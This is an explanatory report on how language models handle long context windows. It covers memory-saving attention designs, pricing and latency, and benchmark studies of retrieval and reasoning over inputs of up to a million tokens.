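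Multi-head latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token, from which every head derives its keys and values. This saves memory but requires fitting each token into a smaller record. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it in its models up to V3.2, its main model at the end of 2025. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues point out that the work of reading the input still grows with the square of its length. They work for Subquadratic, which sells a competing method, but they are clearly right about this.

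With a sliding window, each token can look back only a fixed distance, so the cache and the work per token stop growing once the text is longer than that distance. Google's Gemma models use this in some of their layers. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because each layer can pass it along by another window's length. However, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes that it travels a much shorter distance than the window length multiplied by the number of layers. Ramirez and colleagues say that models restricted to fixed patterns of this kind have failed tests of finding information in long texts. A sliding window alone would be nearly useless for a fault that involves six files spread across a codebase.

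Sparse attention selects which tokens to attend to based on their content. DeepSeek's 2026 models are the best-documented example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two alternating kinds of layer. In the first, the model merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one, scores the merged entries for relevance to the current token using little computation, and applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. In the second, the model merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged. With a million tokens in the window, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. Its cache is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 ordinary key-value heads.

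V4.1-Flash, which followed in September 2026, goes further. Some of its layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, and it stores most cached numbers in about four bits each, a quarter of the usual size. In the second half of the network, one layer scores the whole input and selects a pool of candidate entries, for example 16,384, and later layers each pick 512 from that pool. The main cache takes up 890 bytes per token. Lengthening the input from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

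| Model | Cache per token | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B without shared heads (hypothetical) | 8.3 MB | 8.3 TB | 826 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 MB | 516 GB | 52 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 MB | 131 GB | 13 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB | 89 GB |

The last column is hypothetical, since none of these models accepts 100 million tokens, but it shows how quickly Magic's comparison became outdated. Two years after Magic calculated that a cache of that length would need 638 chips, a published design would need only two.

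Sparse attention can miss important text. If the scoring step gives a low rating to the one line that explains a bug, that line is left out of the attention step that follows. Merging has a similar drawback, because several tokens share one entry and their exact wording may not be preserved. The scoring also has to cover the whole input for every token, so the total work still grows with *n*², even if each comparison takes very little computation. In DeepSeek's earlier version, according to Ramirez and colleagues, the scoring takes more computation than the sparse attention that follows it once the input passes about 52,000 tokens.

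Linear attention and the related state-space models replace the cache with a fixed-size summary that they update with each token, so memory use stays constant and computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. But a fixed-size summary can't hold an arbitrarily long text word for word, and these models do badly when they have to reproduce or look up an exact detail from much earlier. Developers therefore combine them with some layers of full attention, as in Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and Super. If one layer in four has full attention, the cache shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but it still grows with the input, and the full-attention layers eventually account for most of the computation and memory.

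The Chinese company MiniMax combined linear with full attention in its M1 model, but went back to full attention in every layer for M2. Ramirez and colleagues report that hybrid versions of M2 matched full attention on standard tests during development, but were clearly worse at larger scale on problems that take several steps of reasoning. The software for running them was also less mature. This is only one company's experience, and the later Qwen and Nvidia models show that others judged differently. It still matters for a reversal, because work on a large codebase is mostly reasoning in several steps, and a long window that needed less compute but weakened that reasoning would not be worth it.

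Subquadratic says its sparse method avoids these compromises because both selection and attention take work proportional to *n*. The company reports that the method needs 64.5 times less computation than full attention at a million tokens, and that a single layer runs 56 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2. For the newer SubQ Savant, it reports a 575-fold reduction at 4 million tokens. These figures are the company's own and cover only the attention layers, so the gains for a whole model must be smaller.

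### Long texts to learn from

A stretched window lets a model accept a long text, but the model also needs training on long texts to learn to use it. *E^2-LLM* (2024) criticizes position interpolation for requiring training texts as long as the new window, a separate round of training for each length, and a lot of GPU memory.

Training texts long enough to fill a million-token window are scarce. A million tokens is nearly 14 copies of *The Great Gatsby*, and most web pages and articles are far shorter than a novel. Few texts are that long, apart from large codebases, long series of books and the records of big organizations, many of which are private. A developer can fill the window by joining short documents, but then nothing at the end depends on anything at the beginning, so training doesn't teach the model to use information from that far back.

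Developers deal with this by doing most of the training on shorter texts. According to *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), Meta raised Llama 3's window from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens in all. The 600 steps that Peng and colleagues needed used about 2.5 billion. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but Meta evidently thought that a good long window took much more than stretching the positions. DeepSeek trained the sparse attention of V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the model's advertised window. Ramirez and colleagues, whose long inputs need less computation, trained mainly at a million tokens and partly at 2 million. Developers can also train on artificial text. Magic published results for a model trained on pairs of random character strings, which a program can produce at any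 length, though learning to match strings is very different from learning to follow an argument through a book.

### Why flagship windows stayed near a million tokens

Google DeepMind held back the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its high cost, according to Epoch AI. Google hasn't published enough about the model's design to calculate that cost, but if its cache were like that of the largest Llama 3 model, storing it would have taken about 65 H100s per user at 10 million tokens.

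Customers paid these costs through surcharges. Willison recorded most of the prices below, and *The million token models*, a newsletter article, gives those for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Date | Model | Surcharge above | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128,000 tokens | $3.50, then $7.00 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,000 tokens | $1.25, then $2.50 |
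| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 tokens | $3.00, then $6.00 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 272,000 tokens | $2.50, then $5.00 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | $5.00 |

Every surcharge for long prompts doubled the input price. With GPT-5.4, the higher rate applied to the whole session once a request crossed the limit. Anthropic dropped its surcharge on March 13, 2026, so a 900,000-token prompt that had cost $5.40 with Sonnet 4 cost $2.70 with Sonnet 4.6. Long prompts may have become cheaper to process, or Anthropic may only have decided to spread their cost over all its customers.

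A few dollars is little for one question about a codebase, but it adds up when an AI agent calls the model hundreds of times, sending the full text each time. An engineer who has read the code doesn't reread all of it before every decision. Developers can avoid part of this repeated processing by saving the key-value cache between calls. When Google introduced such a service in May 2024, it halved the price of reused text but charged $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens. At the long-prompt rate of $7 per million tokens, each call that reused a million tokens saved $3.50, so two calls within an hour saved more than the storage cost.

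The user also has to wait longer for an answer when the input is long. *The million token models* says that the first token can take more than two minutes to appear when the window is full. In a test that Willison passed on, the small Qwen model took 350 seconds to read 120,000 tokens on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip, then wrote 31 tokens a second. Subquadratic reports much shorter delays for SubQ Savant, 10 seconds at a million tokens and 45 at 4 million. These delays grow roughly in proportion to the length, as expected if the computation is linear, but again only the company has measured them.

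By late 2026, memory is no longer the main obstacle to longer windows, at least for designs like DeepSeek's. At 890 bytes a token, a window of 10 million tokens would need less than 9 GB, but V4.1-Flash's window is only one million tokens. DeepSeek still says that reading long inputs takes a lot of computation, even though V4.1-Flash uses only half as many of its weights for reading as for writing. A window ten times as long would also require training texts that hardly exist, and accuracy tends to fall as inputs grow. Most customers would probably benefit more if developers spent the same effort making the first million tokens cheaper and more reliable.

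## Finding information in a long input

By 2026 the best models could find a single planted sentence in a million tokens almost every time. They were much less accurate when the text contained several similar passages. Earlier models had failed at far shorter lengths when the question shared no words with the passage that answered it. A model's effective context length can therefore be a few thousand tokens on one retrieval test and several hundred thousand on another.

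### The needle test

In November 2023, Greg Kamradt was one of the first people to test how well GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 could use their long context windows. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes his method. At a random point in a long document, Kamradt inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was, and a correct answer had to mention the sandwich and the park. Both models did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was in the middle.

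Developers worked hard on this test, and their models soon did well at it. Lee writes that Claude 3 was much better by March 2024. According to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 finds a single needle in a million-token input 96% of the time, and Gemini 3 does so 99% of the time.

The test is easy because the question repeats most of the needle's words, so a text editor's search command would find it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle is easier to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that it contains all the evidence the model needs. The test is still useful as a minimum, since a model that can't find the needle at 100,000 tokens is unlikely to manage anything harder at that length. But passing it proves little about other tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, found that performance became less reliable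 as inputs grew, even on simple tasks, one of which involved little more than repeating words.

### The position of the answer

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how much the position of the answer in the input affects a model's accuracy. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. For each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search program had chosen the other passages for their relevance to the question, so the model couldn't identify the right one by topic alone. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

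The table shows the results for two models with 20 passages.

| Position of the right passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| Right passage only | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth. It then did slightly worse than when it was given no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. These inputs averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens, so the problem did not require a long text. A version of the same model with a window four times as long scored within 0.3 points of the original at every position. Claude-1.3's score varied by only about 4 points across positions.

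The models already knew many of the answers, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have found the right passage less often than its score of 53.8% suggests. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used a list of pairs of random identifiers. The model received the first identifier of one pair and had to return the second. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly with up to 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, although in the first test it had answered fewer than 61% of the questions correctly with 20 passages. It could evidently find an exact match anywhere in the list, so the hard part of the first test was distinguishing a passage that answered the question from similar ones that didn't.

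Training can reduce the effect of a fact's position in the input. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a model of 7 billion weights trained on artificial questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After this training, the model lost much less information from the middle of its input. Sensitivity to position therefore seems to be more a weakness of particular models than a fixed property of long windows, though researchers were still publishing remedies for small models in November 2026.

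### RULER

*RULER* (2024) extends the needle test to 13 tasks. Eight are variations on finding needles, such as finding several at once. In another, the model has to follow a chain of variables through a long text. One line might set X1 to 12345, a line thousands of tokens later set X2 equal to X1, and a third set X3 equal to X2. The model must then name every variable whose value is 12345, which requires combining all three lines. In two tasks the model has to find the most common words in a long list, and in the last two it answers questions about passages hidden among others. A program scores the answers by checking whether they contain the expected words or numbers.

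The tests covered 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models had perfect scores on the ordinary needle test, but almost all lost accuracy on the other tasks as the input grew, though larger models did better. Some failed to ignore irrelevant passages that resembled the right one. Others copied text from the input without answering, or answered from their training instead of the input.

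RULER's advantage is that a program can generate its tasks at any length, each with a known answer. But its needle tasks still let the model match words in the question with words in the text, so a harder test had to prevent this.

### Questions that share no words with the passage

In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues wrote questions and needles with as few words in common as possible. The input consists of extracts from books in random order, with one needle added, a sentence about an invented character. In one item the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. An answer is correct if it names Yuki.

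The model has to know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden and infer that somebody who lives next to the building has been to the city. The word "Dresden" appears nowhere in the text, and the relevant sentence doesn't contain "has been to" either, so searching for those words wouldn't find it. The same model usually answers correctly when the text is short, so it has the knowledge and can make the inference. The drop in accuracy on longer texts is therefore mostly a failure to find the sentence or recognize that it matters.

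Lee reports these results:

| Model | Short text | 32,000 tokens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 70% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 48% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 22% | 27% |

Llama 4 Scout missed almost four in five questions when using only 0.3% of its advertised window. A harder version of the Dresden question asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony. Accuracy fell further on such questions.

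The benefit of shared words is clearest in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
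| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B correctly answered three quarters of the RULER questions but only 4% of the NoLiMa questions. Wording explains only part of the gap, because the NoLiMa questions also require an extra inference and the RULER questions concern facts that a model may already know. But the inference stayed the same as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's NoLiMa score still fell by a factor of more than seven. Adjusting each model's position encoding based on the question raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 8.3% for Qwen3-4B.

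A model can also do better if software removes most of the text first. In *UNREAL*, Ginsburg (2026) used a language model's own internal representations to choose the relevant chunks of a text, then gave the model only those. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy on NoLiMa rose from 1.0% to 24.83%. So in some cases the model could answer the question but had been unable to find the relevant sentence in the full text. About three quarters of the answers were still wrong, perhaps because choosing the right chunk is hard for the same reason as finding the sentence.

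*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and required models to cite the planted sentence as evidence. The citation separates models that found Yuki's address from models that guessed a name. Some versions also include a second planted sentence that contradicts general knowledge, to test whether a model relies on the text or on what it learned in training.

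### Several passages that look alike

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, is difficult for a different reason. The input is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, with many other requests in between, and receive a different poem each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth poem about rain. Finding a poem about rain is easy, but the model must work out which one came sixth and copy it without mixing in lines from the other seven. Researchers call this the eight-needle setting.

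In OpenAI's version of the test, the score for each item measures how closely the reply matches the wanted passage:

match ratio = 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of characters in the stretches the two texts share, and *T* is the total number of characters in both. A perfect copy scores 1, and a wrong poem scores a little above 0 because any two poems share some letter sequences. An average of 76% therefore doesn't mean that the model returned an exact copy of the right passage 76% of the time.

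Guessing also raises scores more when there are fewer needles. A model that finds every poem but chooses among them at random is right 50% of the time with two needles and 12.5% of the time with eight. To score 80%, a model that guesses whenever it can't identify the right poem would have to identify it in 60% of cases with two needles and about 77% with eight.

GPT-5 scored 95.2% with two needles and up to 128,000 tokens, according to *OpenAI-MRCR*, LLM Stats' ranking of nine models. The next best, a version of MiniMax M1, scored 76.1%. But results from different developers are often impossible to compare. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), a public ranking of models, notes that MRCR and the needle test each have several versions. Google tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR, and Meta didn't specify which needle test it had used for Llama 4.

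### Epoch AI's 80% length

Epoch AI combined two tests into a single measure of effective context length in mid-2025. One was MRCR with two needles. The other was Fiction.liveBench, in which a model answers questions about stories cut to different lengths, up to 192,000 tokens. For each model and each test, Epoch fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length:

accuracy = *a* − *b* · log₁₀ *L*

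Here *L* is the input length in tokens and *b* is the number of percentage points the model loses each time the input becomes ten times as long. The length at which accuracy reaches 80% is then

*L*₈₀ = 10^((*a* − 80)/*b*)

Epoch averaged the two lengths to get one number per model. The table sets the results for five models beside their advertised windows.

| Model | Advertised window | 80% length | Share of window |
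|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Scout had the longest window of the five and the shortest 80% length. OpenAI's o3, with a fiftieth of Scout's window, had an 80% length about 270 times as long. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other, and o3, which has the smaller window, had an 80% length about 50 times as long. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3 writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Four models in Epoch's table have a second entry marked "8k", which most likely means they could use up to 8,000 tokens for such reasoning. Their 80% lengths in those entries were four to eight times as long as in their ordinary entries. Claude Sonnet 4's, for example,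 rose from 2,611 to 13,533 tokens.

On the fitted line, Scout scores below 80% on these two tests at any length over 464 tokens, though it may still find some information in longer texts. A model that follows stories poorly may do so even when the story is short. *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which Scout's recall began to decline only past a million tokens. Scout may have a different effective length for each task. CodingFleet cites a rule of thumb that models reliably use 50% to 65% of their advertised windows, but no such rule can hold when the shares are as far apart as 0.005% and 88%.

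The figures for individual models are also imprecise. Suppose a model scores 85% at 1,000 tokens and 80% at 10,000, losing 5 points for each tenfold increase. If it scored 2.5 points higher at every length, its 80% length would be about 32,000 tokens instead of 10,000. A small difference in accuracy changes this length more for models whose scores fall more slowly as inputs grow. Epoch's table has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, March 25, which were supposedly the same model or nearly the same, but their 80% lengths are 122,505 and 13,643 tokens.

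Epoch also had to estimate some lengths, because it had results from both tests for 30 models but from only one for another 26. It based these estimates on the relation between the two tests, which explains only 37% of the variation. If Epoch used an ordinary mean to combine the tests, lengths of 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens would average about 500,000, which describes neither result. Fiction.liveBench also stops at 192,000 tokens, so any length beyond that, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's 877,000, is extrapolated from results on shorter stories.

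Epoch estimated from these lengths that the models' ability to use long inputs was growing about 3,000x a year, with a 90% interval of 200x to 20,000x. The data cover only 254 days, from the first model to the last, and very few models had reached six-digit lengths. Growth of 3,000x a year comes to about 260x over that period, which agrees with Epoch's headline figure of more than 250x in nine months. The best model at the end was 128 times as good as the best at the start, but without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it would have been only 21 times as good. Progress was clearly rapid, and much faster than the growth of windows over the same months, but the annual rate is only a rough guess.

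The choice of two needles affects the result even more. In the eight-needle setting, Epoch found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model by its measure, scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. The model's effective length was therefore about 8,000 tokens on this harder version of one test, compared with hundreds of thousands on the two tests Epoch chose. Epoch says its measure is "far from the ultimate test of all long-context abilities".

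### Scores at a million tokens and beyond

Within a year, models could do well with eight needles at a hundred times that length. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 76% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a newer version of the test, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). The news site Aigazine reports 78.3%, and about 18.5% for earlier versions of Claude. The two Opus 4.6 scores may differ because of different settings, but both are too high to be explained by guessing, whereas the earlier versions scored not far above random choice among the eight passages.

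Other models with the same advertised window were far behind at first:

| Model | Input length | Eight-needle MRCR v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million tokens | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | up to 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |

Gemini 3 scored 99% with a single needle but 24.5% with eight, which suggests that finding a passage and telling it from similar ones are largely separate skills. The eight-needle score is only about twice what it would have got by picking one of the eight at random. OpenAI doubled its score between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. CodingFleet describes that drop as a deliberate trade-off in favor of honesty, but doesn't make clear why honesty should reduce accuracy on this test. Anthropic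 released the newer model anyway, so it presumably thought that other improvements mattered more to customers.

Anthropic describes the long-context progress of its later flagship, Claude Fable 5, in terms of extended tasks. It says the model stays focused "across millions of tokens" and gives the example of a card game, Slay the Spire, in which access to saved notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. This is evidence of a useful ability, but notes in a file can make up for poor retrieval from the context window, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5 would do on a test with eight needles.

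The evidence at greater lengths comes from companies that sell long windows. Subquadratic reports that SubQ Savant scores 92.6% on RULER's 13 tasks at 4 million tokens, about 31 times the longest input in the original tests. Eight of the 13 are needle tasks, and if Savant had a perfect score on those, it would average only about 81% on the other five, so the result is less impressive if its scores were uneven. The company lists no competitor's score at that length. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over several documents, Savant scores 84.5%, compared with 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so at ordinary lengths it is roughly as good as other companies' mid-sized models.

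A high retrieval score matters for work on a large codebase. A model can't take account of a definition it fails to find, and programs are full of near-copies, such as old versions of a function or settings that differ between two products. A model that scores 76% with eight needles at a million tokens is much less likely to confuse such copies than one that scores 25%.

But a search tool can find every line that contains `camel_to_snake`, the function name from the CaseConverter example, in a project of any size. Even a perfect model does no better than that tool on the ordinary needle test. A model would have an advantage if it could find relevant passages that an engineer wouldn't know how to search for, such as a rule in one file that makes a change in another unsafe, when the two files use different names for the same thing. Of the tests described here, NoLiMa comes closest to measuring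 this ability, and GPT-4o already failed 30% of its items at 32,000 tokens. Even NoLiMa is easier than the engineer's problem in one respect, because each question implies that there is something to find.

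## Reasoning over a long input

Once a model has found the right passage, it usually still has to calculate, compare or draw a conclusion. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that models do this less accurately as the input grows, even when they can recite every word they need. Small open models lose much of their accuracy within 30,000 tokens. The best models lose far less and have improved quickly on inputs of about 100,000 tokens, but most still become clearly less accurate as the input approaches a million tokens.

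### When the model already has the facts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find facts in a long input from its ability to reason with them. They took short problems, put the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In the simplest task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add up three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming exercises. In a separate run, the researchers tested retrieval by asking the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted only exact copies as successes.

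The table shows the results for two open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Model and task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Exact recital, no filler | Exact recital, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
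| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B, exam questions | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

Du and colleagues summarize the losses as 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. Both ends of the range come from the two small models. Llama lost 85 points on sums, and Mistral lost 13.9 on exam questions with 7,500 tokens of filler. Llama's retrieval was also imperfect, since it recited the facts for its sums exactly only 83% of the time. Mistral's result on sums is the most convincing, because it could recite the facts 99% of the time but got 2% of the answers right.

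The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. The two models still lost 7 to 48 points at 30,000 tokens. One problem sets x1 to 100, makes x2 equal to x1 and asks for x3, which is x2 + 46. With 25,000 blanks in front of the question, the model calculated that x2 was 100, then answered that it couldn't determine x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

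In a further test, the researchers moved all the blanks to the front, so that the facts came directly before the question, and the losses were 7 to 20 points. In another, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model then processed the same words as in the short version, with only a gap in the position numbers, and lost 8 to 50 points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and some results are erratic. Llama's loss on sums with masked filler, for instance, was 70 points at 26,250 tokens and 50 at 30,000.

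The three closed models were much steadier, although the researchers tested them only with blanks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and 1 on exam questions, while Gemini gained 6 in mathematics. Claude's score on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude had probably stopped answering in the required form. The researchers did not measure retrieval in these models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence for a loss despite perfect retrieval therefore comes only from the two small models.

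If length itself lowers accuracy, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues tested this by having the model recite the relevant facts, then giving it a new prompt with only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score also rose by almost 6 points when there was no filler, so part of the gain did not come from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER's two question-answering tasks, and only 0 to 2 points at 128,000 tokens.

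### Chroma's study of context rot

Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, tested 18 models in July 2025. Its software picks out relevant passages for a model to read, so Chroma benefits if customers conclude that short inputs work better. But it published its code, and the design is sensible. The researchers kept the question and answer fixed and changed only the amount of text around them, using eight lengths and 11 positions in nearly 200,000 model calls.

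The researchers wrote one question and eight one-sentence answers for each of two collections, Graham's essays and a set of research papers. Some answers resembled the question closely and others only loosely. In short inputs, the better models found even the loose matches. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loose matches than for the close ones. The difficulty of the matches can't explain this decline, because the same ones had been easy in short inputs. The position of the answer made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

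The researchers then added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. The distractors offered a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the author no longer thought was the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some lowered it more than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident but wrong answer.

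All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, though one might expect a planted sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma does not explain this result or the decline in general.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Every model did better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. Asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Reasoning before answering improved scores with both versions, but they stayed higher with the short one. Because the short version also removes the need to search for the relevant parts, the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from length and how much from searching.

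Chroma also had models copy a row of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, such as a single "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Every model copied less accurately as the row got longer. In one run with 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. However, the output in this test is as long as the input, which gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than a short answer does.

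A short input is better only if it contains everything the model needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. A standard search that returned ten passages found at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly from such passages, and 86% from the complete articles mixed with 20 others. That comparison favors the long input, which was certain to contain the facts. In a fairer comparison, search and full text drew on the same 11 research papers, and all five models scored higher with the full text, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 38 questions, the smallest margin amounts to about two answers. Chroma's results are a good reason to remove irrelevant text, but they don't show that search software can do it without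 removing something important.

### Looking something up after reasoning

Reasoning can also make retrieval worse. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on a long list that paired each number with a random string. In the plain version, the model received a number and had to return its string. In the other version, it first had to solve a mathematics problem whose solution was the number to look up. As the list grew, the models still solved the problems well but then often returned the wrong string.

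| Model | Plain lookup, 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | After a problem | Plain lookup, 64,000 to 128,000 tokens | After a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| ProLong 8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

The extra length is too small to explain this. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B wrote only about 400 to 460 more tokens than it did for a plain lookup, which is less than 1% of a 64,000-token input.

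To find out what went wrong, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had solved the problem correctly and stopped it just as it began the lookup. They inserted the right number and the exact characters that come before the string in the list, so the model only had to copy what followed. With the shorter inputs, Llama copied the string correctly in 40.7% of cases, about half its rate in plain lookup. It had usually identified what to look for but failed at the copying. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the related text a model writes while reasoning acts as a distractor, but they did not test this directly.

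Their remedy, also called RecaLLM, lets a model open a quotation at any point in its reasoning. Until the model closes the quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage found word for word in the input or in the model's earlier output. The quotation is always exact, but it may be the wrong one. The researchers therefore trained the models on 20,000 tasks to quote the right passages at the right moments. On long inputs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at looking something up after working on a problem rose from 7.5% to 86.3%. Llama's average on RULER at 128,000 tokens rose from 42.2% to 66.4%.

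Just asking a model to cite the line numbers that support its answer can also help. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on the paper's version of NoLiMa by 9 to 19 points for inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did not benefit.

An engineer tracing a fault keeps switching between thinking and looking things up, so a model with this weakness would struggle with a large codebase even if it did well on needle tests. But Whitecross and Rahimi tested no large models, and the success of their training suggests the weakness can be fixed.

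### Losses by skill up to a million tokens

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models, including most of the leading ones of early 2026, on inputs that doubled in length from 8,000 to a million tokens. They scored seven skills separately and averaged each over the whole range of lengths:

average = Σ (*ℓ*ᵢ₊₁ − *ℓ*ᵢ) · (*s*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (*ℓ*ₙ − *ℓ*₀)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score at length *ℓ*ᵢ. Wider intervals get more weight, so the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens gets half of the total weight. The reported loss is the percentage by which the average up to a million tokens is below the average up to 128,000. A model's score at exactly a million tokens is usually lower than either average.

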